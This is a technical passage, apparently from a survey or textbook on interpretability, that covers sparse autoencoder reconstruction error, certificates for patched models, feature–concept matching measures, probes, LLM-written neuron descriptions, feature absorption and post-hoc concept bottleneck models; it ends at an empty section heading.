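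One study used about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to fit and test linear formulas that predict a dictionary's error from the original activation. On held-out activations, the formulas explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length for most dictionaries, but less in the first and last few layers. The error itself, including its direction, was harder to predict, and the formulas for it explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the dictionary.

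When a dictionary keeps failing to rebuild the same directions, a linear formula can predict the resulting error, so some of the missing variance may belong to features that a larger dictionary would learn. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well than others reconstructed the linear part, and their features were less interpretable. The nonlinear error still raises the patched model's loss in proportion to the size of the error.

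Larger dictionaries also have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which average explained variance doesn't show. A researcher trying to explain one particular decision may be working on a passage that dictionaries of every size reconstruct badly.

Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. Searching for a better set of active entries for each activation, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced it very slightly. Predicting part of it from the dictionaries of earlier layers helped more.

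Later work on massive activations explains some of the leftover error, but probably not this pattern. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of every text, and in Llama-3.1-8B the massive activations occur mainly at the first token. Delisle and Tan's correction also left substantial error in every model, including about 22% of the content variance in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its length. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Gurnee, who found that reconstruction errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of the same length do. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappears when the random changes are replaced with changes that point from one real activation towards another. Random changes are apparently a weak baseline because they mostly have little effect on the later layers.

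### Certificates for patched models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether a patched model keeps enough of the original's predictive ability to support a guarantee about the original. They first run a large sample of text through the model and collect every dictionary entry that ranks among the 64 most active at least once. The patched model may use only entries from this pool. They then prove that

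original loss ≤ patched loss + average change in loss + Δη,

where η is the share of new texts that need an entry outside the pool and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. To make Δ finite, they mix each model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing. Since they measure everything on a sample, the certificate also includes a margin for sampling error.

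A certificate is informative, or non-vacuous, if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. A stricter version must hold for every possible pool of the same size. All three tested models passed. The sample sizes shown here are for the stricter version, and losses are in bits.

| Model | Original loss | Patched loss | Certificate | Stricter version | Uniform guessing | Texts needed |
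|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 | 3,008 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 | 5,008 |

Testing Llama-3-8B directly on the same number of texts gives a much tighter limit on its loss, 5.59 bits, so such a certificate is useful only as a test of the dictionary. The test is lenient, even though it counts the damage about twice by adding the change in loss to the patched loss, which already includes the added loss. With unlimited data and a complete pool, a dictionary passes if the damage is less than half the gap between the original model's loss and that of uniform guessing, which for Llama-3-8B allows almost 6 bits of damage per token.

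The results for Llama-3-8B vary greatly by layer. The last column below gives the certificate with unlimited data, which must be under 16.97 bits.

| Layer | Patched loss | KL divergence | Same top prediction | Best possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
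| 20 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layers 4 to 16 can never pass, regardless of how much text is tested. Layer 20 passes the stricter version after 450,000 texts, and layer 30 passes it after 10,000. But the model patched at layer 20 matches the original's top prediction only 36% of the time, so an explanation built on that dictionary would describe a model whose top prediction usually differs from the original's.

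Early layers do worse partly because their dictionaries are less accurate, not only because a longer g gives an error more chances to grow. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and patched activations after zero, one, two or more further layers. At layers 4 and 8, the patched activations were already distorted before any further layers, and the distortion grew severely within a layer or two. At layers 24 to 30, the distortion started small and barely grew, so the computation after these layers also amplifies errors less.

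The layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern in Llama isn't a general law about depth. The very poor results for Llama's early layers may also partly reflect the test, which keeps the 64 largest entries of every dictionary, even those trained with a different rule.

### Readable information and preserved behaviour

Two dictionaries can have the same reconstruction error and preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, while another changes the second to (0, 1.5) and leaves the first unchanged. Both have the same squared error and use one dictionary entry per activation, but they distort information in different coordinates.

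To measure such distortion, Deshpande fits a linear formula, called a readout, to predict some target from the activations, then fits a new one to the reconstructions and compares the predictions. If X is a table with one activation in each of its n rows, the readout's predictions for a list of targets y are K<sub>X</sub>y, with

K<sub>X</sub> = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Here λ sets a penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. The distortion for y is ‖K<sub>X</sub>y − K<sub>X̂</sub>y‖², where X̂ holds the reconstructions.

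This measure weights u and v more evenly than squared error does. Dropping a direction adds its variance to the squared error, so dropping u adds 100 times as much as dropping v. Averaged over all possible targets, the readout error from dropping a direction with variance s is proportional to (s/(s + λ))². With λ = 1, this is 0.98 for u and 0.25 for v, a ratio of about 4. A method that can keep only one direction would still keep u, unless the researcher weighted targets that depend on v about four times as heavily.

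Deshpande then trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small. One autoencoder in each pair minimized the usual reconstruction error, and the other also minimized readout distortion. In three pairs, the second autoencoder had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion on new activations, and its reconstruction error was equal or very slightly lower. It also gave a 1% to 3% lower KL divergence between the original and patched models on ordinary text.

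The improvement didn't extend to every behaviour. In a standard test, the model has to choose which of two names in a sentence completes it. The original model is right 99.7% of the time, and patched models were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new autoencoders than with the ordinary ones. Researchers can refit a readout to the reconstruction, but the network's later layers have fixed weights. A further test on another small model, Pythia-160M, checked whether readable information had become concentrated in a few features. Probes that used five features each detected labelled concepts slightly less well with the new autoencoder. These results cover only one layer of one small model and a single pair of autoencoders from another, but they show that one of the three properties can improve while another gets worse.

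A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately and preserve the model's behaviour while still giving poor explanations. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that runs auctions, deciding who gets each item and what they pay. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries on one layer, for auctions with two bidders and five items. It explained about 99.996% of the variance. When its reconstructions replaced the layer's activations, the probabilities of who gets what changed by a total of 0.003 per auction, and payments by 0.0005. But the activations have 64 numbers and the autoencoder may use 32 entries at a time, so it can reconstruct them without discarding much.

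A language model then wrote a short explanation of each feature, and a second instance used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active in new auctions. When the second instance predicted activity, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since about half of the test auctions were active cases. It found 67% of the active cases. Kong and colleagues also strengthened and weakened each feature, and for 165 of the 512 features, the economic outcome named in the explanation moved steadily in the expected direction.

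One of the explanations linked a feature to bidders who gain little from the auction, but predictions of the feature's activity based on that explanation were right only 35% of the time. The choice of explanation does not affect the autoencoder's reconstruction score, because explanations are not used to rebuild the activation.

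## How closely features track human concepts

To test whether a feature tracks a concept such as "written in French", researchers record how active the feature is on many inputs and compare its activity with labels that show where the concept is present. The labels come from people, existing datasets or another model.

### Scores for one feature

Imagine a collection of 10,000 texts, 100 of them in French, and two features that might carry that concept.

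| | French | Not French |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A active | 90 | 210 |
| Feature A inactive | 10 | 9,690 |
| Feature B active | 18 | 2 |
| Feature B inactive | 82 | 9,898 |

The usual measures answer different questions about these counts. The last column scores a feature that is never active.

| Measure | Question | A | B | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do the feature and the label agree? | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
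| Precision | What share of the texts that activate the feature are French? | 30% | 90% | – |
| Recall | What share of the French texts activate it? | 90% | 18% | 0% |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Of the texts that are French or activate the feature, what share do both? | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely does activation rise and fall with the label? | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |
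| AUROC | How often does a French text activate the feature more than another text does, counting ties as half? | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Feature A has an accuracy of 97.8%, although 70% of the texts that activate it are not French. A feature that is never active would have a higher accuracy. A's AUROC also looks excellent, because its 210 false alarms are a small share of the 9,900 non-French texts. Feature B is rarely wrong when it is active but misses 82 of the 100 French texts.

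The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(c − c̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(c − c̄)²),

where a is the activation, c is the label, and ā and c̄ are their averages. It can take the strength of the activation into account, whereas precision, recall, F1 and IoU need a threshold that separates active from inactive.

Precision and recall can also suggest a better name for a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) interpret high precision with low recall as a possible sign that the feature tracks a narrower concept, such as French nouns. Low precision with high recall suggests that the feature tracks a broader concept or responds to several unrelated things.

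### Overlap of regions

In images, features can be compared with human concepts pixel by pixel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts. It counted a unit as active at the 0.5% of positions where its values were highest, and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between those positions and each concept's regions over the whole dataset. It called the unit a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU was above 0.04.

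The cut-off of 0.04 for counting a unit as a concept detector is low. Two regions of equal size reach it if they share just under 8% of their area, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the lack of any justification for it. Scores are low partly because each unit is counted as active on a fixed 0.5% of all positions. If a concept covers 12.5% of positions, a unit can't score above 0.04 even if it is active only where the concept appears. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer,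 they accepted 37% of the labels, compared with 82% of human-written ones.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 unit activations of a layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the later layers can undo it exactly, so the network's outputs need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, because many concepts now lay in directions that no single unit matched.

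### Probes and control tasks

A probe can combine several units. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, to detect over 100 properties of text in seven language models. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the property.

How well a feature appears to match a concept depends on the examples used to test it. If a researcher looking for a "politician" neuron compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will score well, because few random words refer to people. If the researcher compares politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. When two concepts always occur together in the data, their labels are identical, so a feature gets the same score for both on every measure.

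A probe that reads the whole activation may also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on part of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

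| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorizing random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

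*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. The paper proposes a different kind of control. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that the errors of the two approaches are the same apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice they favour much the same probes.

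### The best of 50,000

A probe on one feature is too simple to memorize a vocabulary. However, that feature has to be chosen from a dictionary, and when the dictionary is large, some feature can easily match the concept by chance.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts contain a concept, and each of a dictionary's 50,000 entries is active on 10 texts picked at random. On average, an entry is active on 0.1 of the concept texts. But about four entries will be active on three or more, so the best entry has a precision and recall of at least 30% despite having nothing to do with the concept. On new texts, its precision would drop to about 1%. With ten times as many texts and the same proportions, the best chance match would have a precision of only about 7%, so chance matches are most misleading when the concept is rare and the sample is small.

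The effect also appears in real dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares dictionary entries with labelled attributes of photographs. It reports inflated scores for untrained autoencoders and attributes them to the larger pool of candidates. Rare attributes also matched badly. The features matched to purple underparts retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that attribute.

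Testing the chosen feature on fresh data removes most of this advantage. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains autoencoders on one part of the data, selects features on a second and judges them on a third. It includes only concepts that occur at least 60 times in the part used for scoring. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead uses knockoffs to limit the share of reported matches that are false. Knockoffs are artificial decoys that resemble the real features but have no link to the labels beyond that resemblance. A feature counts only if it clearly beats its decoy.

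### Descriptions written by language models

Labels exist for only a few concepts, and someone has to think of the concept first. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both choosing the concept and labelling it. GPT-4 read passages that showed where a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short description. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages from the description alone. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

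Of the 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they are "simply describing a correlation".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fitted each description and searched a large text collection for strings that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the sentences that fitted its description, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday".

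The original scores did not reflect such errors because half of the test passages Bills and colleagues chose contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other half were random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, a test with five random passages has a 0.5% chance of including one.

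*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less compute-intensive test called detection. A language model reads the description and a passage, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. The test used 100 passages without the feature and 100 with it, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength. Descriptions written from only the strongest activations were concise and good for ruling out passages without the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations, which a test restricted to strong activations would not have revealed. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples covered more cases but were sometimes too broad.

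EleutherAI, the research organisation behind this method, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Detection scores also overstate how reliably a description picks out a feature in ordinary text, because half of the test passages contain the feature. A description that lets the model recognise 90% of active passages and rule out 90% of inactive ones scores 90%. But if the feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages, the model will flag 90 out of 10,000 correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged passages will contain the feature. Many dictionary entries are active in far fewer than 1% of passages.

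Scores also change when researchers repeat the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the wording, the random choice of examples and the model that writes the descriptions. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable measure overall, but the ten features with the highest detection scores on one random choice of examples overlapped with the top ten on another hardly more than they would by chance. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

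In a related measure, fuzzing, a language model judges whether particular tokens have been highlighted correctly. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.59 for detection. But van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every variation they tried, including simple rewording of the description. Their experiments covered two models and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. The results are still a good reason not to trust a list of "most interpretable features" from a single run.

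### Which measures notice a wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the measures. They paired each unit with the labels for its best-matching concept, then damaged the labels in two ways. The first test deleted a random half of the positive labels, which mimics a description that is too narrow. The second doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which mimics a description that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score after either change.

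When a feature perfectly matches a concept present in 1% of inputs, deleting half of the positive labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.5% and AUROC only from 1 to about 0.998.

The table shows how often the score fell noticeably in experiments on vision and language models. The names of the measures follow the definitions above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap "precision" and "recall" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity.

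| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Pearson correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Of 18 measures, only five clearly passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly, which matters particularly for sparse autoencoders, whose entries are rarely active. Even a sound measure can fail when researchers test it on a biased sample, as in the work of Bills and colleagues (last row).

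Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose concept they already knew, such as output neurons that each stand for one class. Pearson correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Its score dropped to 0.66 with the strongest-and-random sample. They consider passing the label tests necessary for a good measure, but not sufficient.

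### Absorption

A feature can miss cases that fit its description because a more specific feature is active instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead and carried the information about the first letter.

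An autoencoder can reduce its penalty on active entries by merging two directions into one entry. If (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for "short", the word "short" produces the activation (1, 1). Two entries rebuild this activation with values of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better if its "short" entry combines both directions and its "starts with S" entry stays inactive for that word.

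Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only together with the first, the entry for the first became inactive whenever the second was present. In Gemma, switching off the "short" entry affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other entry. The effect disappeared once they removed the entry's "starts with S" component.

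Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of the right words and miss an arbitrary 5%. A concept can also split neatly into several entries, which is harmless. One dictionary had separate entries for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and a probe that used both detected the letter much better than a probe that used either alone.

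Chanin and colleagues measure absorption as a fraction of the words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. They count a word as absorbed when all the main features for that letter are inactive and one other feature carries the information. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases in which several features share the information or the main feature is only weakly active. Looking at a feature's strongest activations can't reveal absorption, because the failures occur on inputs where the feature is inactive. A feature meant to detect deception could therefore miss the cases that matter most.

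Features can also become inactive when only the wording of a text changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. When the autoencoders kept 32 features per activation, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time. With 128, they stayed active only 49.7% of the time, even though reconstruction improved. More of the active features were then close to the cut-off, where a small change in the text can let other features displace them. Some of the lost features may have represented the wording itself, in which case they should have become inactive.

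### Concepts in a game

Games allow a cleaner test, because researchers know which concepts matter for a decision. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. On each turn, the agent puts one object from a board into one of four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects the move. One of two rules applies, and the two rules assign each shape to different buckets. Squares, for instance, belong in bucket 2 under the first rule and bucket 0 under the second. The agent has to work out which rule applies from the rejections.

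Having two rules helps separate concepts that occur together. Under the first rule alone, every accepted move with a square would also be a move to bucket 2, so no measure could distinguish a "square" feature from a "bucket 2" feature on those moves. With both rules, the two concepts no longer always occur together.

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations and labelled 10,000 decisions by the chosen shape and bucket. For each concept, they grouped all features with at least 80% precision and counted the group as active if any feature in it was active. The groups for shapes had an average recall of 78.5% and a precision of 72.2%. The groups for buckets had 100% recall but only 51.3% precision.

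A group can be less precise than any of its members. If four entries are active on the same 80 correct decisions and each is also active on 20 different wrong ones, each entry has a precision of 80%. The group is then active on 80 correct and 80 wrong decisions, so its precision is 50%. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, a bucket group with full recall and a precision of 51.3% is active on about half of all decisions, so its perfect recall is much less impressive. The selection rule also sets no minimum number of activations, so an entry that is active on a single decision can qualify by luck.

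Some entries looked more informative. One was active early in a game when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This fits a strategy of trying one rule and switching after a rejection, which the agent also appeared to follow in the games that Tan and colleagues examined. But this entry's profile comes from its 64 strongest activations, so it doesn't show what the entry does when weakly active.

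Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's preferences among moves, in addition to rebuilding the activations. This encourages it to keep information about shapes and buckets. They did not test whether changing any of the entries would change how the agent plays.

### Present or used

If a feature scores high on new data, well above what a lucky choice would produce, and similar concepts have been ruled out, then the activation contains information about the concept. The rest of the network may not use that information. In the earlier example of an activation with two numbers, u and v, the output depended only on v. If u were 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, a feature that read u would get a perfect score on every measure in this section, but setting u to zero for every text would not change any output.

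Huang, Geiger and colleagues also distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* applies this distinction to Network Dissection, because a unit's overlap with a labelled region doesn't show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. A low score is inconclusive too. The rotated network had lost most of its detectors but none of its information, and Gemma could still name the first letter of "short" when its "starts with S" feature was inactive. Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires an intervention.

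## Concept layers fitted to a frozen model

A concept bottleneck model's decision must depend on the concept scores, because the last step receives nothing else. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained networks with a list of concept scores from the start, and also tried to read the same concepts from ordinary networks with linear probes. The probes' scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck's.

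Few datasets have the concept labels this kind of training needs, so the post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps an existing network and adds the list of concepts afterwards.

### Building the layer

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the layer in three steps:

1. Freeze the network and cut it near the end, so that each input x gives an activation a = h(x).
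2. Learn a projection π that turns the activation into one score per concept.
3. Replace the rest of the network, g, with a simple classifier q, and train q to predict the correct answers from the scores.

The original model is g(h(x)), and the new one is q(π(h(x))). The classifier q is usually linear and trained with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, so a person can see which concepts count towards each answer.

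The projection can be learned from a separate labelled dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images with and without a concept to find its concept activation vector v, as in TCAV. They then calculated the concept's score as a · v / ‖v‖². For a network that detects malignant skin lesions, they learned eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from another collection of lesion images. The new model's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original.

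If nobody has labelled examples of a concept, a vision-language model can supply the labels. CLIP, which is trained to match images with text, can score how well each of the task's own images fits the concept's name. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses a language model to list visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, to find them in the images. It drops concepts that the detector never finds. This removes non-visual concepts such as "loud music", which an earlier method had used to classify images.

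Concept labels from a separate dataset are usually reliable, but the images in that dataset may look different from those of the task. A vision-language model can label the task's own images, but its labels may be wrong.

### A partly new decision-maker

The classifier q learns from the correct answers rather than the original model's outputs, so it can correct the original's mistakes, make new ones and rely on different concepts. For example, the bank's model that decides by postcode might also encode income in its activations, and a new classifier trained on repayment records could use income instead. The new classifier's weights would describe its own decisions exactly, but they would not describe how the bank's model decides.

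Researchers usually compare the two models by accuracy, which can't reveal such a switch. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% for the original network and 58.8% for the new model. Two models with these accuracies could in principle make the same prediction for as few as 20% of the photographs.

In *SurroCBM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a concept-based surrogate to match the original model's outputs, so fidelity is part of the objective. But the surrogate learns its concepts from the inputs, without using the original model's activations.

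Accuracy drops when there are too few concepts for the task. With 170 concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 image classes fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 68.0% with a hybrid that adds a second formula, r(a), which takes the activation directly as input. The concept weights stay the same, but the decision now also depends on r(a), which doesn't use named concepts.

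An editing experiment shows the effect of that unnamed part. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs did not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights. Over ten such scenarios, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in the pure version but only 5.8 in the hybrid. Such edits are useful, and they show that q relied on the dogs, but not that the original network did.

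### Random concepts

High accuracy doesn't show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. The meadow photograph from earlier has an activation of (3, 4) and a score of 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If we name two arbitrary directions, (2, 1) and (1, −1), "feathers" and "rust", the photograph scores 10 for feathers and −1 for rust. A classifier that subtracts rust from feathers also gets 11, and it matches the original for every other activation because (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2), the original weights. It would explain the meadow score by the presence of feathers and the absence of rust, even though neither direction was chosen to represent its name.

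Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let the activation have d numbers, and let a researcher draw k random directions as concepts. The best linear formula on the k scores then approximates any linear formula on the activation, with weights w, to within an average squared error of

λ<sub>max</sub>(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the variance of the activations in their most variable direction.

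Far fewer concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider activations that vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a list z of m numbers. If P is the matrix of random directions, the concept scores are c = Pa = PUz. With at least m random directions, PU almost certainly has an inverse from the left, (PU)⁺, which gives

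a = U(PU)⁺c.

A classifier can therefore rebuild the activation from the meaningless scores and apply the original last step, g, which gives q(c) = g(U(PU)⁺c). If g is linear, so is q. If each activation has 512 numbers but the activations span only 50 independent directions, 50 random concepts would be enough to rebuild them.

Real activations may lie near a curved surface instead. Here, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that enough random projections nearly preserve the distances between points. The number needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. Undoing such a projection may require a nonlinear classifier, so this part of the argument applies less directly to the usual linear classifier.

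Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions as concepts for three collections of photographs and one of artificial images, and trained only the classifier. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and the error in rebuilding the activations fell. Named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

Srivastava and colleagues allowed the classifier only five concepts per class on average. On CUB, concepts picked from 512 random directions gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a "label-free" method that learns named concepts from CLIP and 75.8% for their own method. On the much larger ImageNet, random concepts did worst, with 41.5%, compared with 60.3% for the label-free method and 73.2% for theirs. A tight limit on the number of concepts thus makes accuracy more informative, but accuracy still isn't a reliable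 test, because random concepts beat the label-free method on CUB.

### Judging the projection directly

Since accuracy is a poor guide, Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluate the projection separately from the classifier. They call π faithful if it minimizes

E[L(π(h(x)), c)],

where c is the list of true concept labels, L measures the mismatch, and the average is over inputs from the task itself. This is a different property from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it requires the scores to match the true concepts but not to describe how the original model decides. It is also relative to what the projection can express. If no linear projection can detect a concept, the least bad one still counts as faithful.

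For concepts learned from a separate dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of learning across domains:

error on the task ≤ error on the separate dataset + d̂/2 + Ω + λ.

Here d̂ measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for the limited sample, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on both datasets. d̂ is estimated by training a classifier to tell from the activations which dataset an image came from. If the classifier is wrong for a share ε of images, d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). When the two sets are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and d̂ is 0.

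The bound quickly becomes useless. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the term d̂/2 is already 0.8, whereas random guessing gets a yes-or-no concept wrong only half the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both datasets, but that doesn't guarantee that one linear projection can detect it in both. However, d̂ still ranked datasets well. Its correlation with the actual increase in error was above 0.9 across pairings of four sets of artificial images. Computing it also requires no concept labels for the task.

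For labels from a vision-language model, what matters is how the mistakes relate to the activations. Let c̃ be the model's label, c the true one and ĉ the projection's output. With a linear projection and the usual losses, training on c̃ stops when E[(ĉ − c̃)a] = 0. For the result to be best for the true labels as well, E[(ĉ − c)a] would have to be zero. But

E[(ĉ − c)a] = E[(ĉ − c̃)a] + E[(c̃ − c)a],

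and the first term on the right is already zero. The projection is therefore faithful if the labels are perfect, or if their errors are uncorrelated with every number in the activation.

Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show water, and a neuron has the value 1 for those 50 and 0 for the rest. A labeller makes ten mistakes about whether a water photograph also shows a boat. If all ten are false reports of a boat, the average of error times activation over the 100 photographs is 0.1, and the projection learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If five are false reports and five are missed boats, the errors cancel and the average is 0.

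### The Elements experiment

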